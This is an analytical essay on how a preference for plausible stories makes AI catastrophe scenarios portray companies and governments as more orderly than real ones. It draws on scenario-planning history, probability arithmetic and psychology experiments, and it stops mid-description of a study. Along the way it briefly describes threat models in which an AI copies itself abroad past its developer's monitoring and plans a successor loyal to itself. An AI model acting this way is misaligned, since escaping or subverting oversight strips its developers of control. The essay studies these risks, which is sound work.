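# How the demand for plausibility biases AI threat models toward orderly institutions

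## What a threat model is and what it means to filter one for plausibility

A threat model is an account of who or what could cause a harm, by which steps, and past which safeguards. Engineers wrote such accounts to protect computer systems from attackers, and researchers now write them for the catastrophes that advanced artificial intelligence might cause. AI threat models also describe people, such as the staff of the company that trains an AI system and the officials who supervise it, so the writer has to decide how well those people do their jobs. Writers also want readers to believe them, and a story in which a ministry loses a memo, or two executives refuse to speak to each other, can look contrived. If writers drop such details for that reason, their threat models will contain companies and governments more orderly than real ones, and estimates of danger based on them may be off. This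 is a hypothesis, and there is evidence for and against it.

### Threat models and scenarios

In *A polycrisis threat model for AI* (2025), the philosopher Adam Bales treats an AI threat model as a systematic assessment of particular mechanisms by which AI might lead to catastrophe. His example is the power-seeking model, an assessment of whether highly capable AI systems will seek power, acquire it, and then use it to kill or disempower humanity. A critic can attack each step separately, for example by asking why a system would want power or who would fail to stop it.

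Some developers define threat modelling more narrowly. One company's safety framework, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), defines it as identifying how "threat actors" could use frontier AI (the most advanced models) to produce catastrophic outcomes. Regulators often prefer the term "risk modelling", because "threat modelling" has a specific meaning in cybersecurity. The wider sense is more useful here because confusion inside a company can contribute to a disaster that nobody intended.

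A scenario is a story of one possible course of events, written to inform planning or forecasting. Herman Kahn, a strategist at the RAND Corporation, a research institute with close ties to the US military, took the word from Hollywood after the film industry had switched to "screenplay". According to *Defining scenario* (Spaniol and Rowland, 2019), he liked that the word emphasized creating a story more than forecasting.

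Here is an invented scenario based on the power-seeking threat model. In March a company trains an AI system that can do most of the company's own research. In May a monitoring tool shows that the system has copied files it had no reason to access. The security team writes to the chief executive, who suspends the system that afternoon and calls the government. Officials arrive within two days and agree on a response. By then the system has placed copies of itself on computers abroad. The threat model is the general claim that an AI system could get past its developer's oversight. The scenario is one case of it, with dates and characters, and the same threat model could support hundreds of others.

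Scenarios matter because official risk assessment builds on them. Developers can use the European Union's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) to demonstrate compliance with the EU's AI Act. A developer that signs it identifies the large-scale risks of its model, develops scenarios for each, bases its risk modelling on them, and estimates the probability and severity of harm. The Code asks only for an "appropriate" number of scenarios at an appropriate level of detail, which leaves much to the developer's judgement. OpenAI similarly reports in its *Frontier Governance Framework* that it develops both risk scenarios and threat models. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) has analysts choose "discrete, plausible risk pathways", break each into measurable steps from a hazard to a real-world harm, and put a numerical estimate on every step. Steps outside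 the chosen pathways get no estimate of their own.

*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) objects that people mostly express fears of extinction from AI in vague terms, without the steps that would lead from present systems to catastrophe. Any writer who supplies those steps has to choose among possible ones, usually by how plausible they seem.

### Plausibility and probability

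Probability is how likely an event is, on a scale from 0 to 1. Plausibility is how well a story fits what the person judging it already believes about the world. The two can differ in either direction. In a room of 23 people, the probability that at least two share a birthday is slightly above one half, but most people find this hard to believe when they first hear it. A sensible minute-by-minute forecast of next week's board meeting is easy to believe, but it will almost certainly be wrong in some detail.

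Plausibility therefore depends on the audience as well as the story. Eidinow and Ramirez's *The Aesthetics of Story-telling as a Technology of the Plausible* adopts a definition on which a theory is plausible when it fits practical findings, people's ideas and feelings, and the opinions and cultural categories of others. It also summarises a 2014 history of the words "plausibility" and "probability" by Ramirez and Cynthia Selin. One of the earliest senses of "plausibility", from 1558, was "the disposition to approve". In the eighteenth century "probability" became a mathematical term, while "plausibility" kept its older sense of seeming believable. The Bayesian school then made the distinction less clear again by treating probability as a degree of belief. Eidinow and Ramirez write that Bayesians use probability to measure belief, whereas plausibility only proposes something to believe.

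Scenario planners deliberately chose plausibility as their standard, at first to widen people's thinking. The decisive case is the oil company Royal Dutch Shell, whose history *Living in the Futures* (Wilkinson and Kupers, 2013) describes. In 1965 Shell introduced the Unified Planning Machinery, a computer-driven system that forecast six years ahead. It got a lot wrong even within that span and lasted only until the early 1970s. Alongside it, Ted Newland, and later Pierre Wack, began to write alternative stories about the future. They avoided both an American approach, associated with Kahn, that had come to emphasise how likely each outcome was, and a French one concerned with what ought to happen. They insisted that a scenario should first of all be plausible.

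Part of their objection to probabilities was technical. As Derbyshire, Feduzi and Runde, in *Borrowing from Keynes' A Treatise on Probability*, explain, Shell held that probabilities assume a complete list of mutually exclusive outcomes. If the outcomes on the list are A₁ to Aₙ, their probabilities must satisfy

P(A₁) + P(A₂) + … + P(Aₙ) = 1.

An outcome that nobody has imagined is missing from the list, so the planner has already assigned its share of the total probability to the listed outcomes. (A catch-all entry for "all other causes" reserves some probability, but somebody still has to guess how much.) Over decades, the unimagined outcomes may be the ones that matter. Derbyshire and colleagues add their own objection, that a probability doesn't show how much evidence it is based on. A tennis expert who knows that two players are evenly matched and a stranger who has never heard of either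 may both put the odds at 50 per cent.

The other part was psychological. Managers at Shell assumed that the future would look much like the present, and a plausible story could get them to consider something else. Scenarios from 1971 and 1972 described a shift of power from oil consumers to oil-producing countries. In 1973 the team called business as usual implausible, and the Arab oil embargo followed within months. Wack knew that the method had limits, and compared it to feeding a goldfish, where the bread has to go in front of the fish, "but not so far that the goldfish can't get it."

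In the early years he let his team consider any scenario that nobody could show to be implausible by logical reasoning. That produced too many scenarios, so he began to require that a scenario be convincing. The new test is much stricter, because under the old one an odd scenario stayed in until someone refuted it.

Shell's approach spread. Wilkinson and Kupers cite a US government estimate, about ten years old when they wrote, that 85 per cent of the scenario studies surveyed were based on Shell's process. When Spaniol and Rowland collected 77 definitions of "scenario", "plausible" was the fourth most common term, after "future", "description" and "possible". They conclude that a scenario should be possible and plausible, and they repeat the advice that it works best when it is "neither too obvious nor too strange".

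Scenario planners never fully agreed about whether to use probabilities. *Should Probabilities Be Used with Scenarios* (Millett, 2009) reports that the first generation of planners at Shell and two other centres rejected them outright, and contrasts this with the argument that Bayesian probabilities can take in imagination and expert judgement as well as past trends. Choosing the word "plausible" over "probable" may not achieve anything either, since *Adapting Scenario Planning to Create an Expectation for Surprises* (Derbyshire, Dhami and colleagues, 2025) found that people read the two words in much the same way.

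AI researchers have inherited the planners' test. Bales, for example, aims to show only that the catastrophe he describes is plausible enough to deserve further thought, and says he is not trying to outline the most probable future. He compares this approach to NASA's practice of studying how a mission could fail without arguing that it will.

### Orderly institutions and institutional disorder

An orderly institution is an organisation that a writer pictures as acting with one purpose, following its own rules and carrying out its decisions competently. The company and the government in the invented scenario are both orderly in this sense. The warning goes straight to the person who can act on it, he acts the same day, and the officials agree with one another. An orderly institution can still be reckless or lose.

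Institutional disorder means departures from that picture, such as confusion over authority, personal conflict, blunders, reversals, leaks and improvisation. The hypothesis concerns three broad kinds of disorder.

An organisation is in institutional chaos when its people do not know who is in charge, or when orders fail to arrive or contradict each other. For example, on 30 March 1981 a gunman shot President Ronald Reagan while the vice-president was away from Washington. Secretary of State Alexander Haig told reporters that he was in control at the White House and gave the wrong order of succession, leaving out two members of Congress who were ahead of him.

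Personality conflict is distrust or dislike between particular people that changes what an organisation does. In November 2023 the board of OpenAI dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with the directors. Most of the staff threatened to quit. Within five days Altman was reinstated, and three of the four directors who had removed him were leaving the board.

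Improvisation is action people make up during a crisis, outside any plan or procedure. After an oxygen tank exploded on the Apollo 13 spacecraft in April 1970, the crew sheltered in a lunar module whose air filters would not last three men the whole journey home. Engineers in Houston worked out how to use plastic bags, cardboard and tape to fit the main cabin's square filters to the module's round openings. Improvisation saved lives there, but it can also create danger, as when an engineer switches off a safety check to keep a service running.

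Real episodes usually mix the three, and the OpenAI dismissal involved plenty of chaos and improvisation. A disorderly version of the invented scenario would too. The chief executive is on a long flight, and two deputies each think the other has the authority to suspend the system. The head of security has not spoken to the head of research since a quarrel over budgets, so the warning goes through a lawyer and loses its urgency. On the second night a junior engineer pulls out a network cable without asking anyone, which may prevent the catastrophe that the delay has made more likely.

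### Where a detail can drop out

A plausibility filter is any step in making a scenario where someone drops a detail because it seems unrealistic, however probable it is. Someone could drop the quarrel between the two department heads for this reason at any of four points.

A scenario that seems implausible may never occur to the writer, and some methods exclude it before writing begins. In the common procedure known as intuitive logics, planners first define two "extreme yet plausible" outcomes for each important factor, so whatever they think implausible does not shape the stories they then write. Filtering this early is the hardest to study, because it leaves no deleted text.

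The writer may instead think of the quarrel, put it in a draft and then take it out. Perhaps it reads like soap opera, or a catastrophe that depends on a grudge seems contrived. Only the writer knows the reason, unless earlier drafts or notes survive.

If the quarrel is still in the draft, reviewers may object to it. Eidinow and Ramirez describe how planners build plausibility in conversation. One person tells a story, a second doubts it, and the first revises it until both accept the result and take it to a third. They compare this to debugging software. The process removes mistakes, but it can just as easily remove true things that the second person finds odd. Wilkinson and Kupers report that leaders at Shell rarely dismissed a scenario as irrelevant or too dangerous to share, although they sometimes asked for rewrites. Some organisations write the test down. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness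 Framework* lists five criteria for the dangerous capabilities the company tracks, and the first is that the risk should be "plausible". That rule applies to whole risks, so it could exclude a route to disaster without anyone discussing a quarrel.

Finally, readers may refuse to believe a published scenario that has the quarrel in it. Schmidt-Scheele (2020), in *‘Plausible’ energy scenarios*, notes that people widely assume plausibility to be the measure of effective scenario work. Readers of AI scenarios apply this measure to institutions as well as to technology. A post on the forum LessWrong, *It's 2030 and we fucked up how did it happen*, prompted a discussion comparing *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors, with the story of an AI called Sable, from a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. *AI 2027* was rated "much more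 realistic", partly because it relies less on a sudden jump in capability and partly because of its "plausible lab and national-security institutions". Writers who expect such judgments can adjust their next draft to suit them, so the readers' filter also affects scenarios before publication.

### The hypothesis and its rivals

The hypothesis contains three claims, and each can be true or false separately. The first is that threat models contain less institutional disorder than real crises do. The second is that writers and reviewers leave disorder out because it seems unrealistic. The third is that this omission shifts conclusions about danger in a predictable direction. Writers might also omit disorder to keep the story simple, to persuade, to be tactful about real people, or because nobody has a tractable way to model a feud.

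To find out whether threat models leave out disorder, someone has to count how often published scenarios and wargame rules include confusion, feuds and improvisation, and then compare the result with the record of real crises. The comparison is essential because a scenario with one blunder has too few only if comparable events usually had more.

Testing the claim about cause requires evidence of how people judge stories and why they cut them, such as laboratory experiments and authors' accounts of their own editing. The rival explanations also predict different patterns. If writers leave out disorder out of tact, scenarios about fictional companies should show more of it than scenarios about real ones. If they leave it out for simplicity, they should cut orderly complications, such as a routine legal review, as readily as quarrels.

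The claim about direction needs evidence from cases in which disorder made an outcome worse and cases in which it made the outcome better, plus an argument about which would dominate in a crisis over AI. A threat model that omits the feuding department heads understates the chance that a warning gets lost, while one that omits the junior engineer understates the chance that somebody stops the disaster by accident. If the two errors were about equal, leaving disorder out would make estimates less reliable without pushing them up or down.

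## Why the single most likely story is more orderly than the likely world

Suppose a scenario writer knew the exact probability of every event and did not care whether anyone believed her. If she chose the most likely next event at each step, her scenario would still be more orderly than the world it describes, for purely arithmetical reasons. A shortage of disorder in published scenarios therefore does not by itself show that their writers found disorder hard to believe.

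### The conjunction rule

The probability that two things both happen is

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A).

P(A and B) equals P(A) times P(B given A). Since P(B given A) is at most 1, P(A and B) can never be larger than P(A). This is the conjunction rule, which people often break when they judge detailed stories. "The chief executive suspends the system" is at least as probable as "the chief executive suspends the system after a shouting match with the head of research", because the first statement is true in every world where the second one is.

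Orderly details also make a story less probable. "The chief executive suspends the system that afternoon, after reading the security team's letter" is less probable than the bare statement. How much less depends on how likely each detail is, given everything before it. A detail with a probability of 0.9 leaves the story nine-tenths as probable as it was, while one with a probability of 0.1 leaves it a tenth as probable. A writer who wants plenty of detail with the least loss of probability will therefore choose the orderly version whenever order is the more likely outcome.

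Eli Lifland, a co-author of *AI 2027*, says in episode 50 of the AI safety podcast *AXRP* (2026) that vague statements are more likely to be true, but that a specific hypothesis can be worth writing down even if it is unlikely.

### Twenty steps

Suppose a scenario has 20 steps, and each goes in an orderly way with probability 0.9, whatever happened at the others. Call a step that goes wrong a disruption. Just over a million different stories are possible (2²⁰). The probability that all 20 steps are orderly is

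0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.122.

The probability of a story with one disruption at a named step, say the seventh, is

0.9¹⁹ × 0.1 ≈ 0.0135,

which is a ninth as much. Naming a second disruption divides the probability by nine again. The all-orderly story is the most probable of the million, and the writer makes her story less probable with every disruption she adds.

Yet the probability of at least one disruption is 1 − 0.122 = 0.878, and the expected number is 20 × 0.1 = 2. There are 190 different stories with exactly two disruptions. Each is very improbable, but their combined probability is 0.285, more than twice that of the all-orderly story. So two is the most probable number of disruptions, even though the most probable single story has none.

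The all-orderly story is the modal path, the single most probable sequence of events. A typical path resembles what usually happens, which here means a story with roughly two disruptions. Information theorists have a related idea, the typical set. *The typical set and its relevance to Bayesian computation* (2020) quotes Bob Carpenter's rough definition of it as the region where random draws tend to fall.

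David MacKay's textbook chapter *The Source Coding Theorem* (2003) shows how different the most probable outcome can be from typical ones. MacKay takes strings of 100 symbols in which each symbol is a 1 with probability 0.1 and otherwise a 0. He prints 15 strings drawn at random, which have between 7 and 16 ones scattered through them, and below them the most probable string, which is 100 zeros. That string is almost five million times as probable as even the likeliest of the 15, but it looks like none of them. Its probability is only about 1 in 38,000, whereas the 20-step modal path had a probability of about 1 in 8. The modal path of a longer, more detailed scenario is therefore less likely to come true.

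In these examples, order was the likely outcome at every step. But the most likely path can be orderly even when disorder is more likely than not, because an institution can usually go wrong in many ways and follow its procedures in only a few. Suppose order has a probability of 0.4 at some step, and six kinds of disruption have 0.1 each. A writer who compares all seven possibilities will choose order, even though the probability that something goes wrong is 0.6. If she first asked whether anything would go wrong, she would answer yes and then look for the most likely disruption.

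*AI 2027* started with the broad question when choosing its fictional AI's goals. Lifland says the team first settled on the answer they thought most likely at a high level, that the AI would not share human goals. They then picked one specific set of goals, to which they gave a probability of perhaps 10 or 20 per cent. A writer could treat institutions the same way, by deciding roughly how many things will go wrong before choosing which.

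### When disruptions come together

It is unrealistic to treat the steps as independent. If nobody at a company knows who is in charge on Monday, the same is probably true on Tuesday, and a feud that delays one warning can delay the next. To allow for this, suppose that half of all possible worlds are calm, with each step orderly with probability 0.99, and half are turbulent, with each step orderly with probability 0.81. The writer does not know which kind she lives in. The average probability of a disruption at each step is still 0.1 and the expected number is still two, but the all-orderly story now has a probability of

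½ × 0.99²⁰ + ½ × 0.81²⁰ ≈ ½ × 0.818 + ½ × 0.015 ≈ 0.42.

Smooth scenarios now come true in about four worlds out of ten, more often than a critic who assumes independence would estimate. But the turbulent worlds average 3.8 disruptions, and the probability of four or more across all worlds is 0.27, about double the 0.13 under independence. Exactly two disruptions, the average across all worlds, now occur in fewer than one world in ten, so a writer who adds two mishaps to a smooth draft for realism would be describing a rare kind of world.

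Clustering also makes a smooth story harder to interrupt. At the start, the chance of a disruption at the next step is 10 per cent. After one disruption, the writer should be 95 per cent sure that the world of her story is turbulent, and the chance of another at the next step rises to 18 per cent. If the first ten steps are orderly instead, the chance falls to 3 per cent. The longer her story runs smoothly, the less likely a disruption seems. That reasoning is correct within the story, but it is a mistake to apply it to the real world, because she chose the orderly steps herself.

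The difference affects dates. Suppose an orderly step takes one month and a disrupted step takes seven. A story with 20 steps, all orderly, ends in month 20. The median is the month by which half of all possible worlds have finished.

| | Independent disruptions | Clustered disruptions |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of no disruption | 0.12 | 0.42 |
| Probability of four or more | 0.13 | 0.27 |
| Most likely finishing month | 32 | 20 |
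| Median finishing month | 32 | 26 |
| Average finishing month | 32 | 32 |

If disruptions are independent, the date in the most likely story is month 20, but another date is more likely. If disruptions cluster, month 20 is the most likely date, but it is six months earlier than the median and a year earlier than the average.

### Harms's criticism of *AI 2027*

In *Thoughts on AI 2027* (April 2025), Max Harms of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the dangers of advanced AI, applied this kind of reasoning to the AI 2027 scenario. He finds the scenario impressive and shares the fear behind it that AI could soon kill everyone, but he calls it "unrealistically smooth". He expects wild twists over the months it covers, such as a war or the exposure of an important chief executive as a criminal. Each particular twist is unlikely, so adding a few would have made the scenario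 more realistic in its general character but less likely to come true as written.

Harms thinks surprises such as firm regulation or the collapse of civilisation can delay AI by much more than a surprise such as a hardware breakthrough can speed it up. The same is true in the worked example, where a step expected to take one month can finish at most a month early but can run late by any number of months. He therefore thinks humans lose control at the end of 2027 in the single most likely story, though his median date is around 2030 or 2031.

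He connects this with the planning fallacy, the tendency to underestimate how long a project will take. A builder lists 20 tasks and adds up the most likely time for each. If each task usually takes a month but one in ten takes seven, the builder will plan for 20 months, and the average project will take 32. Optimism would make the plan worse, but it can be too short even if the builder is right about the most likely time for every task.

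The authors wrote *AI 2027* forwards, finishing each period before starting the next, then threw the draft away and started again. But they did not simply choose the likeliest step each time, because, Lifland says, they knew this would leave out too many surprises. He gives the example of an extraordinary event with a 3 per cent chance of happening each month. A writer who always chooses the likeliest outcome for the next month will never include it, although it has an 84 per cent chance of happening at least once in five years, roughly the span of the scenario. The authors tried to allow for this, and Lifland now thinks they probably should have gone further.

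Harms's argument explains why smooth stories tend to end early, but the date in AI 2027 came from a forecast, not from adding up smooth steps. *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, published by AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario, reports that when the team began the first draft in January 2024, 2027 was lead author Daniel Kokotajlo's median year for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI better than top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. His median moved to 2028 in February 2025, two months before the scenario was published, and Lifland recalls that changing its dates would have been a lot of work.

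Lifland also says a drawback of including more surprises is that each one gives critics "more ammo". Leaving out surprises for that reason is a plausibility filter, and it can influence a writer at the same time as the arithmetic does. But the two should affect the story differently. A writer who only follows the most likely step will cut strokes of luck and unusual competence as readily as feuds, and she will keep any disruption that is more likely than its alternatives, such as a leak if leaks are common enough. Only a plausibility filter would remove disorder that she herself thought likely.

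Harms predicted that people would look back on *AI 2027* and think it too fast. Early evidence supported him. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) put measurable progress at about 65 per cent of the scenario's pace in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, and by July 2026 they had raised the figure to about 75 per cent. Then in November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) estimated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI's acceleration of its own progress was five months ahead of the scenario. All of them now thought that AI would probably surpass the best human AI researchers during 2027, unless someone deliberately slowed it down. One case cannot settle an argument about probabilities, and a fast scenario should sometimes come true. But the surprise that changed their minds was an acceleration, so the events missing from a smooth story may not all be delays.

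### What a modal path is good for

Publishing the single most likely story is legitimate if the writer labels it that way. No other story at the same level of detail is more probable, and informed readers can allow for surprises themselves.

*AI 2027* describes itself as both its authors' "best guess" and one of many possible futures. Scott Alexander, the co-author who rewrote the text to make it more engaging, was more exact in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*. He suggested reading it as an "80th percentile fast scenario", which means that only about a fifth of possible futures would move as fast or faster. In November 2025 the authors added a note to the scenario's opening, explaining that 2027 had been their most likely year and that their medians were somewhat later. Even so, several newspapers soon compared the old most likely year with newer median forecasts, as AI Futures Project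 complained in January 2026. Kokotajlo's median had indeed moved from 2028 to the end of 2030, but this comparison made the delay look longer.

The single most likely story can still explain a mechanism if it is clearly labeled as such. In *AI 2027*, an AI that does most of a company's research is assigned to design its successor, and plans to make the successor loyal to itself instead of to the company. Readers can check each step of that mechanism, and for this purpose it hardly matters whether the story includes a disruption such as a chief executive's arrest. But some mechanisms consist of disorder, and a story in which every warning arrives will leave out a catastrophe that happens because a warning gets lost between two departments.

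A modal path is unsuitable for estimating dates, however it is labelled. In the clustered example, the smooth story gives the best single guess at the finishing month, but 58 per cent of worlds finish later. A modal path is similarly unsuitable for estimating the probability of harm, because multiplying the probabilities along it gives only the probability of that path, and thousands of other paths may lead to the same harm.

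Testing a plan on a modal path is worse, because it leaves out the conditions in which plans fail. In the clustered example, 98 per cent of the worlds with no disruptions are calm, so a company that rehearses only the smooth story is mostly preparing for calm worlds. Suppose its emergency plan can handle only one disruption. That plan would work in 39 per cent of worlds if disruptions were independent and in 53 per cent if they clustered. A sturdier plan that can handle three would work in 87 per cent if they were independent and 73 per cent if they clustered, so clustering helps the weaker plan but hurts the stronger one. Both plans pass the rehearsal, so the company could see the difference only by testing them on many stories, including turbulent ones.

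## Experiments on how people judge detailed, incomplete and surprising scenarios

Scenarios that follow the modal path would be orderly even if writers knew every probability exactly. In practice writers have to estimate the probabilities, and psychologists have found that people's estimates depend on how coherent a story is, which causes the experimenter lists, and even a single word in the question. Some of these experiments suggest that people would cut disorder from a scenario because it seemed unrealistic, while others suggest that cutting can make forecasts more accurate.

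### Details that fit the story and details that don't

Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, questioned 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul in July 1982. Most were professional analysts, and many had used scenarios in their work. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations at some point in 1983. The other group estimated the probability that Russia would invade Poland and the two powers would suspend relations. By the conjunction rule, the second event cannot be more probable than the first. But the forecasters gave the suspension alone an average probability of 0.14 per cent, and the invasion and suspension together 0.47 per cent, more than three times as much. (These are geometric means, which stop a few high answers from dominating.)

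A question about oil produced a smaller gap. Forecasters gave a 30 per cent fall in American oil consumption an average probability of 0.22 per cent, and the same fall combined with a dramatic rise in oil prices 0.36 per cent. Tversky and Kahneman suspect that anyone who imagines such a fall already thinks of high prices, so mentioning them adds less. Presumably few of the forecasters who read only about a diplomatic break had thought of Poland, so mentioning it added more.

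An added detail has this effect only if it helps to explain something. In one test, students read about a Mr F., picked at random from a health survey, and judged whether it was more probable that he had had at least one heart attack or that he had had at least one heart attack and was over 55. Of 115 students, 58 per cent wrongly chose the second. The experimenters then changed the second statement so that an unrelated man, Mr G., was over 55 instead of Mr F. The extra fact was as probable as before but no longer explained the heart attack, and the share of errors fell to 29 per cent.

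People find a story less believable when one of its details clashes with the rest. Tversky and Kahneman described a dull, compulsive man called Bill to students, who judged it improbable that he was bored by music and also played jazz for a hobby. The students ranked this combination below each of its parts, as the conjunction rule requires.

The same paper describes when a motive makes an action more believable. Students read about a secretive importer with a conviction for smuggling, and ranked possible conclusions of a police investigation by likelihood. Given the statement "Mr. P. killed one of his employees", 23 per cent ranked it above his being a drug addict. This rose to 50 per cent when the statement added that he did it to stop the employee from talking to the police. Tversky and Kahneman found that a motive tends to help if it explains the action reasonably well, seems fairly likely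 in itself, and is not something the reader would have thought of unprompted.

A quarrel between two department heads could pass all three tests. If the plot depends on a warning getting lost, the quarrel explains why it did, and readers may find the loss more believable with the quarrel than without it. An accident, such as the head of security being in hospital that week or somebody mistyping an address, is different because nothing earlier in the story leads up to it and it tells the reader nothing about the characters. Such accidents happen all the time in real crises. On this evidence, a plausibility filter would be selective. Writers would keep a power struggle that drives the plot and cut the illness, the missed flight and the pointless misunderstanding. The finding that forecasters overrate detailed stories is therefore compatible with the hypothesis that writers remove chaotic details,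 because a detail can make a story seem more or less probable depending on how well it fits.

Tversky and Kahneman also warn against relying mainly on scenarios to estimate probabilities, and one of their reasons is close to the hypothesis. A successful plan makes a good scenario because it is a chain of likely steps. A careful plan can fail in many ways, each unlikely, so no single story of failure is convincing even when failure is as probable as success. They do not test this with organisations, but a company following its emergency procedure is carrying out such a plan.

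### What the participants thought the question meant

The main dispute about these experiments is whether the participants made a mistake. It centres on the paper's best-known problem, which describes Linda, a woman who studied philosophy and cared deeply about discrimination and social justice. Of 142 undergraduates, 85 per cent thought it more probable that she was a bank teller and active in the feminist movement than that she was a bank teller. In conversation, however, a person who offers "a bank teller" as the alternative to "a feminist bank teller" may well mean a bank teller who is not a feminist, and students who understood it that way would not have made a mistake.

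Tversky and Kahneman expected this objection. They reworded the shorter statement to say that Linda was a bank teller whether or not she was a feminist, and 57 per cent of a new group still rated the combination as more probable. They also asked 103 practising doctors to rank the symptoms a patient might have by how likely they were. On average, 91 per cent ranked an unusual symptom combined with a typical one as more likely than the unusual symptom alone. The experimenters asked 62 of the doctors how they had understood the question, and 60 said they had taken each symptom to be one among others, so they had not assumed that the typical symptom was absent.

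In 1999, Ralph Hertwig and Gerd Gigerenzer made the broader objection that many people understand "probable" in a non-mathematical sense, such as "believable", which would make the answer about Linda sensible. One of the 1983 experiments avoids the word. Students chose a sequence of colours and would win $25 if it came up in 20 rolls of a die with four green faces and two red ones. One sequence was red, green, red, red, red. Another was the same sequence with an extra green at the start, so it could win only if the shorter one did too. Among the 125 students who played for real money, 65 per cent bet on the longer sequence, which has a more natural-looking share of greens.

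But the wording of a question can make a large difference. When the experimenters asked what percentage of men in a survey had had heart attacks, and what percentage were over 55 and had had heart attacks, 65 per cent of students gave the second group a higher figure. When they asked how many of 100 men belonged to each group, only 25 per cent did. When they first asked how many of the 100 men were over 55, the share fell to 11 per cent. So most people can apply the conjunction rule when they picture countable cases.

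The objection about conversation applies less to the forecasters in Istanbul. Each of them saw only one version of the question, so they had no reason to read "suspension" as "suspension without an invasion", and they all answered on a numerical scale. They might still have estimated how likely a suspension would be if Russia invaded. Tversky and Kahneman checked for this kind of mistake in the heart-attack survey by asking another group what percentage of the men over 55 had had heart attacks. That group's average was 59 per cent, whereas the students who had made the error gave an average of 45 per cent for the combination. Those students had not simply answered the question about men over 55, although thinking about it may have raised their estimates.

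The dispute matters less for threat models than for psychology. Even if Hertwig and Gigerenzer are right, and a reviewer who has to estimate a probability reports how believable the story is, the number will still go into the risk model as a probability. The more serious limitation, which Tversky and Kahneman state themselves, is that they designed their problems to produce errors, so the percentages do not show how often people make such errors in ordinary work.

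### Causes missing from the list

Engineers often work out how a system could fail by drawing a fault tree, a diagram that starts from the failure and branches into its possible causes. No fault tree includes every cause, so careful engineers add a catch-all category for the rest, as the risk analysts Stanley Kaplan and John Garrick recommended in 1981. If this category worked as intended, leaving feuds and lost messages out of a threat model would only slightly distort its estimate of the total danger, because people would assign a larger share of the danger to "other".

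The standard test of this dates from 1978. *Fault Trees* (Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, 2012) reprints the original paper, and *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) gives the instructions and the main figures. College students looked at a fault tree for a car that will not start. The full version had six branches (the battery, the starting system, the fuel system, the ignition system, the engine, and mischief such as vandalism) plus "all other problems". The students estimated how many of every 100 starting failures belonged to each. Other students saw trees with three of the six branches missing and were warned in the instructions that the categories shown probably did not cover all possibilities. Professional mechanics with an average of about 15 years' experience did the same task.

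Anyone who noticed what was missing should have moved its share to "other". The table compares the share people gave "other" with the share it would have had if they had moved everything.

| Participants and missing branches | "Other", full tree | "Other", pruned tree | "Other" if all had moved | Share that moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students: starting, ignition, mischief | 7.8% | 14.0% | 46.8% | 16% |
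| Students: battery, fuel, engine | 7.8% | 22.7% | 61.1% | 28% |
| Mechanics: starting, ignition, mischief | 6.0% | 21.5% | 44.1% | 41% |

Participants gave most of the omitted causes' probability to the causes still listed. Students who saw the full tree blamed the battery for 26 per cent of failures, while those in the first pruned group blamed it for 43 per cent. Slovic and colleagues say the mechanics were almost as insensitive to the omissions as lay people. That seems a little harsh, because the mechanics moved about two-fifths of the missing share to "all other problems", while students with the same tree moved about a sixth. But there were only 29 mechanics, 13 with the full tree and 16 with the pruned one, so the size of their advantage is uncertain.

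In these tasks the estimates had to add up to 100, so omitting a cause could only raise the estimates for the others. A second study removed that restriction by asking how likely a starting failure was from any cause. People who saw a pruned tree judged a failure less likely than people who saw the full one. An analyst who leaves out disorder and divides a fixed total among the listed routes to catastrophe will therefore overstate the orderly ones. If she instead adds up the listed routes to get the total, she will probably underestimate it. But the experiment had no branch for disorder that prevents a failure, such as the engineer who pulls out a cable.

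The "correct" figures in the table come from the participants who saw the full tree, not from repair records. The experiment therefore shows that the two groups disagree, but not that the group with the longer list was closer to the truth. Fischhoff and colleagues also found that people gave a cause more weight when the tree showed it as two separate branches, so a longer list can make its contents look too important.

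In *An Availability Bias in Professional Judgment* (1988), Laurette Dubé-Rioux and J. Edward Russo studied managers and attributed their underestimates of missing causes to availability, the ease with which examples come to mind. If availability is the whole explanation, asking people to think of some missing causes before they give a number should help. In the first experiment of *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment*, people who knew more about a subject were more accurate and less biased than people who knew less, but they still did not allow fully for the missing causes.

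Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, compared availability with two rival explanations, ambiguity and credibility. If the categories are ambiguous, a mechanic who no longer sees a branch for the starting system may count a corroded starter cable as a battery problem, moving the cause to another category without forgetting it. People may also find the tree credible and assume that whoever drew it included everything important, which would make a small "other" category reasonable. Russo and Kolzow varied how credible the story behind the tree was, and separately observed which causes people could think of on their own.

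If availability is the right explanation, a reader who has worked in a dysfunctional organisation should be able to think of the feuds that a threat model leaves out. If ambiguity is, she may already be counting some of those feuds under a broad heading such as "inadequate oversight", so the omission does less damage than it seems to. Credibility is a more troubling explanation, because readers would then infer from a respected author's silence about disorder that it is unimportant, even if the author left it out only to make the story believable.

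Slovic and colleagues also list common ways in which experts overlook routes to disaster. The first is failing to consider how human error can affect a technical system. In their example, the 1979 nuclear accident at Three Mile Island, poorly trained operators working in a badly designed control room repeatedly misdiagnosed the reactor's problems. Slovic and colleagues chose their examples to illustrate the list, so the examples cannot show how often experts make this mistake.

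Derbyshire and colleagues think that even an "other" category of the right size would not be enough, because analysts could still be surprised by what is in it. They argue that analysts should explicitly list as many of those possibilities as they can in a risk assessment.

### Asking for surprises

Derbyshire and colleagues tested the effect of changing one word in the instructions for scenario planning. They recruited 264 native English speakers with university degrees through an online platform. Each participant looked at diagrams of the forces that might affect deaths from COVID-19 in England and house prices in the United Kingdom, along with a recent figure for each. Participants then gave a high and a low value for a date in 2022. The researchers asked one group for "probable" values, another for "plausible" values and a third for "surprising" values. The main measure was the distance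 between a person's high and low values.

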